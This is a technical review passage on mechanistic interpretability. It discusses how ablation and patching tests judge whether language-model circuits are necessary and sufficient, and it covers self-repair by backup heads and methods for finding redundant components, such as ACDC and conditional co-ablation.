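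They then froze only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact. This knockout severely damaged performance, and the damage was slightly greater for larger, more accurate circuits. So a small set of nodes passed both tests. The knockout also answers the objection that averaging in the circuit-only run might remove variation the model depends on without anyone noticing. If the circuit's nodes were irrelevant, freezing them would do no harm.

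The sufficiency result is weaker than it first seems, for two reasons. First, the pruned circuits were often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues fitted a rescaling and a shift of the final logits before measuring the loss, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Second, the result shows that a circuit is sufficient when every node outside it is fixed at its average value. Gao and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which those nodes take values drawn from their whole natural range, and early results showed that this test was much harder to pass.

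Their best evidence comes from a third kind of test, which checks a prediction about the intact model. In the circuit for closing nested lists, one attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list as if it were flat. The unpruned model makes this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. Running the circuit alone could not have provided this evidence, because it shows only what the circuit does when the rest of the network is disabled.

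### Sufficient for one behaviour, necessary for another

Passing both tests supports calling a circuit "necessary and sufficient" only if both tests concern the same behaviour. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the parts of a language model that make bigram predictions, which are guesses at the next token from the current token alone. They trained a mask that kept some of the model's weights and set the rest to zero, so that the remaining weights would imitate bigram statistics. They scored the result using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the actual next token.

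In Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights (excluding the embeddings) produced surprisals that had a correlation of 0.959 with those of real bigram statistics. The full model's correlation was only 0.632, since it uses far more than the current token. The knockout test zeroed the subnetwork in the full model and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Zeroing a random set of weights of the same size and distribution across layers had almost no effect, but zeroing the bigram subnetwork made the model repeat a single frequent token. Zeroing a subnetwork trained to imitate the full model did similar damage, although in Pythia 1B that subnetwork had more than five times as many weights.

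The circuit-only run therefore shows that the subnetwork suffices for bigram predictions, and the knockout shows that the model needs it for prediction in general, which is how Chang and Bergen word their conclusion. Ideally, they say, if a model has behaviour f₀ and a circuit contributes f₁, the model without the circuit should do f₀ − f₁, where such a subtraction makes sense. A model that can only repeat one word has lost much more than its knowledge of which words follow which. They also say that the subnetwork may not be complete, because other weights might reproduce the same predictions.

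If a mask search has enough weights to choose from, it can also find a subnetwork that passes the circuit-only test in a network whose layers never learned the behaviour. With no pressure to keep the subnetwork small, the search found one with a correlation of 0.987 in the trained Pythia 1B and one with 0.896 in a copy with random weights. When Chang and Bergen gave the random copy the trained embeddings, its correlation rose to 0.986. The sparse subnetworks are more convincing because they use few weights and because removing them does much more damage than removing random ones.

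### An isolated circuit on other inputs

Nearly all proteins start with the amino acid methionine. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, studied how ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer trained on protein sequences, applies this rule. When they hid the first amino acid, the model predicted methionine in 57 of 63 varied test sequences, including random strings.

Jedryszek and Crook zeroed the attention and MLP layers one at a time at the hidden position. Only the attention layer in layer 6 proved generally necessary. Removing it broke the prediction in 91% of sequences, mostly because of a single head that reads from a marker at the start of the sequence. That head was far from sufficient, rescuing the prediction in 5% of sequences on its own. A head in layer 1 alone rescued 50%. Together the two heads rescued 100%, but only if the layer-1 head's output reached the layer-6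 head through the network. When Jedryszek and Crook added both outputs directly to the stream, bypassing that connection, the heads rescued 15%. This is a real version of the A → B chain, in which the layer-1 head prepares the query that the layer-6 head uses to look up the marker.

The minimal circuit also depended on which token positions were ablated. Zeroing components at every position, instead of only the hidden one, made the MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 4 necessary, because they also build the marker's representation. Keeping those MLPs active at only the marker or only the hidden position gave 0%, while keeping them active at both gave 100%. Ablating only the hidden position would have missed them, because the rest of the model was still building the marker's representation.

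They also applied both tests to a single channel of information, the values that the core heads take from the start marker. When the heads could take values only from that marker, the model still predicted methionine in every sequence. When only those values were removed, the rate fell to 1.8%. The channel is therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for the prediction at the first position.

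For a hidden amino acid in the middle of a sequence, the full model never predicted methionine, but the isolated circuit did so 41% of the time. The circuit always pushes towards methionine, and in the full model other circuits outweigh it everywhere except at the start. An evaluation of first positions alone would have given the circuit a perfect score, even though it reproduces only half of the rule, which is to predict methionine at the start and nowhere else. A circuit-only run should therefore include inputs on which the behaviour ought to be absent. The evaluation of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small did not include any, as it used only sentences with an indirect object to find.

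### Is the circuit specific to its task?

Another question is whether removing the circuit damages this task in particular. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of school science questions. They used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

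For each of 1,000 examples of a task, an automatic method scored every component, and they kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components that made this cut in at least half of the examples. They did this with two scoring methods and at two scales, first with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the units, and then with single MLP neurons. They zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing anything from a model can hurt it, so they also zeroed a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types from outside the circuit, and defined

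necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the model scores 80% intact, 70% without the random set, and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5. Necessity was clearly positive for most tasks, but it was low for Boolean logic, and for indirect objects when the units were neurons.

They then zeroed one task's circuit and tested the model on another task. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when the circuits of the other five tasks are removed separately. With heads and MLP layers as the units, the gap was 0.7 percentage points for one scoring method and 5.4 for the other. Removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on the science questions about as much as removing the science-question circuit did. With neurons as the units,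 the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Neuron circuits are more specific to their task but less consistent within it, since few neurons recur from one example to the next.

The component circuits fail to be specific mainly because they are nearly the same. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Of the three attention heads, one mostly attended to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attended to whatever tokens mattered for the task. With one scoring method, circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average, while the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23%.

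The components unique to one task's circuit could still have mattered mainly for that task, so Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components and zeroed these separately. For this test they used stricter circuits, containing only components that appeared in every example. Zeroing the exclusive components generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the exception, since zeroing its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

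These results cast doubt on the habit of inferring a shared algorithm from shared components. Li and Subramani cite an earlier finding that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's indirect-object circuit also belong to its circuit for a task about coloured objects. The model may solve both tasks in the same way, or it may need those heads for almost any task, and a knockout on the original task can't distinguish the two. Li and Subramani also mention a more favourable interpretation, in which models generalise by reusing components and the shared core is worth studying for its own sake.

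The result does not transfer directly to circuits that researchers build by hand. The automatic circuits consist largely of MLP layers, up to 98.5% of the components in one Gemma model, and zeroing a whole MLP layer is a blunt intervention, although Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. Wang and colleagues' circuit has no MLP layers. It might well be more specific to its task, but to show that, researchers would have to run the same experiment, removing its 26 heads and testing the model on a different task.

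Specificity also matters for sufficiency. Mechanistic Validity gives the hypothetical example of a circuit that recovers 90% of the logit difference on its own task and 85% on an unrelated one. Such a circuit would pass the circuit-only run without containing anything specific to the task. Li and Subramani's experiments are knockouts, so they don't show whether a model's shared core could perform six different tasks on its own.

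## Backup components and self-repair in real models

Wang and colleagues found eight of the heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit by accident. Each kind of head in the circuit came in several copies, so they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads, which write the correct name to the output, to check that they had not missed one. The model should have failed, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because the eight heads took over as backups.

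Wang and colleagues then repeated their path-patching search in the damaged model and kept the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the logits. They called these the Backup Name Mover Heads. An experimenter who stopped at the knockout would have concluded that GPT-2 small hardly needs its Name Movers, although they are mainly responsible for producing the answer in the intact model.

The eight heads that Wang and colleagues counted as backups behave differently from one another before the knockout. Four act much like Name Movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. The other two copy the wrong name. One of these attends more to the first "John" and copies that, and the other seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John".

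### Measuring the hand-over

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured these heads again while developing a search method for backup components. They also removed the Name Movers with the backup heads frozen at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond.

| Run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.57 |
| Name Movers removed | 2.29 |
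| Name Movers removed, backup heads frozen | about 1.7 |

Removing the Name Movers caused a drop of 0.28, or 11%, which is more than in 2022 but still small. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together caused a drop 1.9 times as large as the sum of the drops from removing each group separately, which is the kind of interaction an OR gate produces.

Together, the backup heads already add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and they add 1.68 once the Name Movers are gone. Their contribution increases gradually as the experimenters remove more of the Name Movers. Preventing this increase in the frozen run lowers the logit difference by a further 0.57. Even then, the model keeps about two thirds of its original logit difference, so something besides these eight heads must also help preserve it.

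### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups might come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that the network learns not to rely on any one part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for backup behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

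They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first is the layer's direct effect, or how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top token. The second is the drop in that logit when they resample-ablated the layer at the last token, using 15 replacement prompts each time.

For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effects of all the later layers again after each ablation. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before, which they called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. When they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, layer 20 partly compensated, while the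 other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers, which tend to lower the logit of the top token in the intact model, also lowered it less once the attention layer that had been raising it was ablated. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering erasure.

A toy model shows how either change can hide a component. The output is x plus the response of a later component, and x normally equals the input, say 5.

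| Later component | Output with x = 5 | Output with x set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure: always adds −x | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair: adds nothing while x is intact, otherwise adds the input | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Ablating x changes nothing in either row, so a necessity test would give the same result for both.

In the Chinchilla model, attention layers taking over a job (the Hydra effect of the paper's title) and MLP layers erasing less together restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. At every layer past 13 of 32, the average compensation was smaller than the loss. Compensation followed the loss most closely at layer 23, where the loss explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP layers erasing less, so this fit is evidence of reduced erasure more than of the Hydra effect. The Hydra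 effect played a larger part only earlier in the network.

McGrath and colleagues' result shows that a model can develop self-repair without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout might still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small. It is also unclear why a model would learn to compensate for ablation, since no one ablates a model in ordinary use and the protection seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, sometimes breaks components by itself, and that this "natural dropout" favors networks that can compensate.

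### Self-repair on ordinary text

The evidence so far came from one narrow task and one set of factual prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, which is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on general text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For most of them they used a million tokens from The Pile, a large public training dataset. They resampled each head's output from unrelated text and defined

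self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 after the ablation, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads of all the models they tested, measured on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The repair was incomplete on average, so ablation usually left a small but noticeable loss. For the same head, repair could be negligible on one token and larger than the head's whole direct effect on another, where the model did better without the head. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between that effect and the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda rejected simple rules, such as that later components always restore 70% of the lost effect.

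Part of the repair involves no other head or MLP layer. The last step before the logits is a normalisation layer, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Call this number S in the intact run and S′ after the ablation. If no other component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

A head with a large direct effect usually points in the same direction as much of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. S/S′ is then greater than 1, which slightly scales up the remaining contributions. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change in the logit is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

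For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a neighbouring head could even raise the correct logit when that head was helping the answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values to compute it. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it as a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect.

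Normalisation does not explain most of the growth in the backup Name Movers' importance. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their clean values, about 80% of that growth remained.

Rushing and Nanda also traced the erasure in late MLP layers to small numbers of neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens. A researcher listing the components that back up a given head may therefore need a different list for each prompt.

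### Less to suppress

The Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had no known purpose in 2022. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in ordinary text, head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers favour another "love", and suppressing it raises the probability of "war". By their measure, this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on GPT-2 small's predictions.

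The negative heads also contribute to self-repair. With the Name Movers gone, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker at that point in the network, so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the knockout, and attributed 39% of the total repair to the two negative heads. Most of the rest came from backup heads. In the intact model, the Name Movers' output makes the negative heads attend more to the name and the backup heads attend less to it. Removing the Name Movers removes both effects, so the negative heads lower the name's logit less and the backup heads raise it more.

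The head also partly solves the puzzle about wasted parameters. Copy suppression lowers the model's prediction error on normal text, so training could produce the head for that reason alone, with repair as a side effect. McDougall and colleagues saw weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda propose a similar explanation for the backup heads, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer improves a draft prediction in the residual stream, and several heads can do the same job. An early signal in the stream marks a name that needs moving, and the first capable head moves the name and probably also marks the job as done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal remains and the next capable head can respond to it.

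They reported three findings that support the hypothesis. Backup heads moved names on general text without any ablation. The backup heads also began to move names when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. Finally, some heads inhibit themselves. For example, in GPT-2 medium, adding three times the output of head 21.1 to the stream it reads reduced its direct effect. Against the hypothesis, induction heads and previous-token heads did not seem to have backups, though this observation was informal. The S-Inhibition Heads also belong to a chain of dependent steps that other layers could not easily repeat.

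### Removal as a dose

On one account of self-repair, damage activates components that were largely dormant. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) proposes instead that the components that seem to respond are already active in the intact model. They counteract the signal from the ablated component, and as the experimenter reduces that signal, they counteract it proportionally less. Most earlier studies deleted the component entirely, which cannot show whether the other components switch on suddenly or respond in proportion to the lost signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* therefore varies the amount of signal.

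They gave four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) statements to judge as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron's activation is a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, they set it to

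a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

The dose λ is 1 when the neuron has its clean value, −1 when it has its value on the partner prompt, and 0 when it is halfway between them and favours neither verdict. Resampling from the partner prompt, which was a dose of 1 on the simpler scale used earlier, is λ = −1 here. For a = 3 and a′ = 1, doses of 1, 0 and −1 give activations of 3, 2 and 1. Zeroing this neuron would be a dose of −2, well past a full swap. The paper attributes some of the noise in earlier measurements to such uncontrolled doses.

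At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner prompt under the matching dose and recorded how much of the margin between "True" and "False" disappeared. A dormant backup should contribute about the same amount until the signal is weak enough, and then jump. The researchers found something much closer to a straight line, which they call the affine law:

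contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes at the neutral dose and γ is its fixed sensitivity to the core. They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. For one late neuron in Gemma, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73 on true statements. The line gives −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at the neutral dose and +0.40 at the full swap. The neuron opposes the right verdict in the intact model and supports it at the full swap, although γ stays the same. An experimenter who saw only those two values could easily mistake the neuron for a backup that the swap had switched on.

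They tested 81 components downstream of the cores, mostly single neurons, and 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the experiments differ, because swapping in the opposite verdict's activation doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

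The researchers also tested GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, treating Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads sit in later layers, where the intervention can reach them. Seven of these responded linearly, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had a slope of −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Of the other six counterweights, five are heads that the paper lists as backup Name Movers. Two more listed backups had slopes too close to zero to count. The second negative head had a curved response, but it receives most of the core's signal through head 10.7, and its response became linear once the researchers also held that head fixed.

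### How far the dose account goes

The straight line is an approximation. The test doses of ½ and −½ lie between the doses used for fitting, and joining neighbouring measurements predicted the responses there with a quarter of the line's squared error. A quadratic had a sixth of the line's squared error. Beyond a full swap, the responses level off. The evidence supports a smooth response within the normal range of activations, but not a linear one in particular.

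Each measurement is also an average over hundreds of prompts. If a component switched on abruptly, but at a different dose on each prompt, the average would still rise smoothly. The experiment therefore shows that the average response is gradual, but the response on any single prompt could still be abrupt.

The midpoint is a problem on the indirect-object task because the partner prompt is the same sentence with the two names exchanged. At the neutral dose, a Name Mover's output is therefore halfway between "Mary" and "John" and still carries names. If a backup head becomes active only when no name has been written, as the iterative inference hypothesis suggests, no dose from 1 to −1 would trigger it, but deleting the Name Movers might. The paper acknowledges that its results don't rule out a genuine switch, meaning a component that has almost no sensitivity to the core in the intact model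 and becomes active only under ablation.

For the documented backups, the two accounts differ less than their terms suggest. Gong and colleagues' figures of 0.57 before ablation and 1.68 after describe heads that already help the answer and help more as the Name Movers are removed. Such heads can have a negative γ and count as counterweights, even though they never oppose the right name. Their gradual response fits the dose account, as does the inhibition McDougall and colleagues found, which is present before any ablation. It looks unlikely that idle heads suddenly become active here, but on either account it is fair to say that the backups take over part of the Name Movers' job.

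### Two meanings of "unnecessary"

The accounts still differ in what a small ablation effect says about the component. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component P that adds 1 to a logit and a later component N that responds by taking away 0.7. Compare it with a component P whose loss recruits a backup worth 0.7:

| Arrangement | Intact | P removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.3 |
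| Recruited backup | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.3 |

P scores 0.3 on a necessity test in both rows. In the counterweight row, that score is a fair measure of P's influence, because N cancels most of what P does even when nobody intervenes. P's direct effect of 1 overstates that influence, and the model has no second route to the answer. In the recruited row, P supplied the whole answer, and the score is low because the model can recover most of the answer without P. Calling P unnecessary is then correct about the damaged model but explains almost nothing about how the intact model reached its answer.

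Restoring P in a corrupted run distinguishes these two simple cases. If the backup's own route to the answer is also corrupted, restoring P recovers 1 in the recruited row but only 0.3 in the counterweight row, because N also responds to the restored signal. With a strictly linear counterweight, the necessity and sufficiency tests agree. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small matters far more when restored than when corrupted, so linear counterweights cannot fully explain its behavior.

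Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited practical harm to circuit studies. Researchers usually only need to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components tend to matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when self-repair hides a large fraction of their effect. Borderline components are easier to miss, and on a narrow task the repair can be complete. It is nearly complete on the indirect-object task, where the three most important heads together appear to contribute only 5% or 11%.

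### A search that found no backup

Researchers cannot find backup components for every behaviour. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, a noun like "engineer" is likely after "The bridge was inspected by the", and a noun like "storm" is likely after "The bridge was flooded by the". The researchers measured this preference as the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of several hundred nouns for things and events.

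For each model, they ranked the connections between components, using gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one, and took the smallest set that recovered at least 85% of the gap between the two prompts. These circuits were fairly large, with about 2% of the connections in Qwen and 7% to 13% in the other models. But the models depended heavily on a small part of each circuit. Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced the score from 1 to between 0.01 and 0.06. None of the other sets of 20 that they tried reduced it below 0.58.

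They then removed each circuit and repeated the search on the rest of the model, which should have found any second circuit that could perform the task. The best result recovered 0.04% of the gap. When they removed only the top 20 connections and searched again, the best results recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%.

The second search adds less than it seems to, because the knockout of the top 20 had already left the rest of each model free to compensate, and almost none of the behaviour survived. A backup strong enough to preserve the answer would have shown up in that knockout, as the backup Name Movers did when the Name Movers were knocked out.

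The position of the removed connections also matters. The link from the input to the first MLP layer has one of the highest scores, and the information that separates "inspected" from "flooded" enters the network at this end. Removing connections there would keep that information from both a main route and a backup. The Name Movers are near the output, where later heads can still read the information that the Name Movers use. The animacy result is therefore good evidence that the models have no way around these early connections, but weaker evidence that the later parts of the circuit lack substitutes.

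Punzo and colleagues note that their search could have missed redundancy spread thinly over many connections, or a backup too large and diffuse to appear as a compact circuit. They add that a different metric or dataset might reveal a backup.

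## Finding the redundant parts that single tests miss

Removing components together can directly reveal which ones are redundant, but the number of combinations grows very fast. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) subsets in total. Each combination needs its own patched run on every prompt. Testing connections between components requires even more runs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) counts about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, which make about 512 million pairs.

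Researchers can test parts in combination if they already have a reason to suspect a small group. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) did this with internal features from the same biological pathway in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Removing two such features together had 0.74 of the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 0.59, so the features are partly redundant. The third feature usually added very little. In a language model the groups are rarely known beforehand, so most automatic searches test one connection at a time.

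### What a greedy search keeps

Conmy et al. designed the best-known search of this kind, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the whole model as the circuit and works backwards from the output. For each connection it does the following:

1. Replace the activation that the connection carries with its corrupted value.
2. Measure how far the remaining circuit's predictions are from the whole model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
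3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, put the clean value back and keep the connection.

This takes only one run per connection. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Conmy et al. report that ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

Step 3 makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When an OR gate has two senders, A and B, the search discards the one it tests first and keeps the other, as in the earlier example. The circuit it returns is sufficient but not necessary, because the discarded sender still works in the intact model.

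A search can also discard the main component and keep a partial backup. In the lossy-backup example, A alone scores 1 and B alone scores 0.7. If the search tolerates a drop of 0.5 and tests A first, it discards A because the score falls by only 0.3, then keeps B, so the final circuit scores 0.7. If it tests B first, it keeps A and the final circuit scores 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, it keeps A in either order. Many small losses, each below the threshold, can also add up to a large one, because each test measures the drop from the previous circuit.

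One could repeat the search in random orders and collect the connections that survive any of them. If two connections are interchangeable, five searches will all keep the same one, and so miss the other, with probability 2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16. Larger groups need more searches, and the combined list doesn't show which connections can substitute for each other.

Chen and colleagues compared ACDC with two other search methods on their one-layer transformer with two heads. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses a gradient to estimate the effect of each connection while every other connection is intact. In the OR version of the transformer, the output stops rising once one head is active, so with both heads intact the gradient is zero and EAP finds neither head. EdgePruning learns a mask over all the connections at once and is trained to keep few of them. It finds one of the two heads, and which one depends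 on the mask's starting values.

### Searching in both directions at once

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to add a denoising test to each of these searches. For a circuit C of limited size in a model M, they minimise the sum of two distances:

D(M on the clean prompt ‖ C on the clean prompt, all other connections corrupted)

\+ D(M on the corrupted prompt ‖ C on the corrupted prompt, all other connections clean)

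The upper line is the usual circuit-only run, which should give the clean answer. In the lower line, the circuit has its corrupted values and everything else has its clean values, and the output must still be the corrupted answer. If the output is the clean answer instead, some part that can produce it is still outside the circuit.

With a score of 1 for the clean answer and 0 for the corrupted one, a good circuit scores 1 in the first run and 0 in the second:

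| Gate | Circuit | Clean prompt, rest corrupted | Corrupted prompt, rest clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| OR | A and B | 1 | 0 |
| AND | A | 0 (wrong) | 0 |
| AND | A and B | 1 | 0 |

For either gate, only the circuit with both connections passes both tests. ACDC's greedy search now adds the two rises in divergence before comparing the sum with τ. Discarding A from the OR gate doesn't increase the divergence in the first run, but it brings back the clean answer in the second, so the search keeps A. It keeps B for the same reason, regardless of which connection it tests first.

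The second run is almost a knockout of the whole circuit, because the circuit's connections carry corrupted values and the others carry clean ones. However, the other connections carry saved clean values, whereas a knockout lets them recompute. The method therefore comes close to optimising completeness in Chen and colleagues' sense, which is how much damage removing the circuit does.

They also use the two directions to sort connections. They search for a circuit once using only noising and once using only denoising. Connections found only by noising are labeled AND, those found only by denoising are labeled OR, and those found by both are labeled additive. To check the labels on the indirect-object task, they removed one or two connections with the same label from the same receiver. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little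 damage. Removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on three tasks: indirect objects, greater-than, and choosing between words like "themselves" and "herself". They used ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning, and compared circuits of equal size at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections.

On all three tasks, removing a combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. The gain was largest for EAP, which misses OR gates completely when it uses only noising. The improvement on this measure is unsurprising, because the new term is so close to a knockout.

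The gain in stability is more informative. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair of circuits disagreed. Adding denoising reduced the average disagreement for every method, task and size. On the indirect-object task, the reductions were:

| Connections in circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
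| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

EAP gains the least, probably because it never picks one substitute at random. Chen and colleagues report only the reductions in disagreement, not its actual levels, so it is hard to tell how much the combined circuits still vary.

Faithfulness improved for EAP but hardly changed for ACDC and EdgePruning, as expected if a single sender of each OR gate is enough to run the circuit. Circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful because they lack parts of the AND gates. Chen and colleagues accept that it is hard to show their circuits are better without a difference in faithfulness, and they describe the contribution as mostly theoretical. They suggest one practical use, in model editing. If one task uses a connection that another task needs removed, an editor can remove it safely when it is an OR connection for the first task.

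The sorting relies on the two circuits having the same size. With a noising circuit of 100 connections, Chen and colleagues varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140. When the denoising circuit was much smaller, many additive connections were mislabeled as AND connections, and when it was much larger, they were mislabeled as OR connections. The errors were acceptable at roughly equal sizes, so they matched the sizes in all their experiments. But two sets of equal size always have equally many members outside their overlap, so exact matching produces as many AND connections as OR connections, whatever the model contains. The result therefore can't show the proportions of the gates, though the labels of individual connections could still be mostly right.

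Those labels fit what is known about the indirect-object circuit. In the OR gates that ACDC found, nearly all the senders to a given receiver have the same function. For example, several Induction Heads feed one S-Inhibition Head, and several S-Inhibition Heads feed one Backup Name Mover. In the AND gates, the senders usually have different functions. An Induction Head, for instance, needs both a Duplicate Token Head and a Previous Token Head. The additive gates contributed the most to the output.

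With EdgePruning, Chen and colleagues trained one mask for each direction and averaged the two. They didn't optimise the combined objective directly because training on both terms at once can make their gradients interfere.

The method detects only connections that show an effect in at least one of the two directions, so it misses a backup head that stays idle until the main head fails. To find the backup head, an experimenter has to disable the main head.

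### Removing the known part first

Gong and colleagues built this step into their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx). The experimenter supplies a set S of components already known to matter, such as the three Name Mover Heads. For every other head u, the method measures how much the effect of removing u grows when S is also removed.

Let z₀ be the intact model's logits, and let z with a subscript be the logits after the listed components have been zeroed. Then

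effect of u in the intact model: δᵤ = z₀ − z₍ᵤ₎

effect of u after removing S: δᵤ|S = z₍S₎ − z₍S,ᵤ₎

score of u = E(δᵤ|S) − E(δᵤ)

E measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change under the intact model's predictions, averaged over prompts. If pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and vᵢ is the change in that token's logit, the variance for one prompt is Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ. Raising every logit equally gives zero, and changing the logit of a very unlikely token adds little to E. The experimenter doesn't have to specify the correct answer.

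The subtraction matters because some heads are important whether or not S is present. A head scores 0 if removing it does the same large damage with and without S, and it scores high if it becomes important only when S is missing.

### A backup that the intact model hides

Gong and colleagues prove that scores taken from the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from a useless component. Their construction has a main path, a backup b and an irrelevant component n. Suppose the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is

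2 × [q + (1 − q) × b]

where q is 1 if the main path is present and 0 if it isn't, and b and n both have an activation of 1, or 0 after ablation. The component n doesn't appear in the formula.

| Removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| b | 2 |
| n | 2 |
| Main path | 2 |
| Main path and b | 0 |
| Main path and n | 2 |

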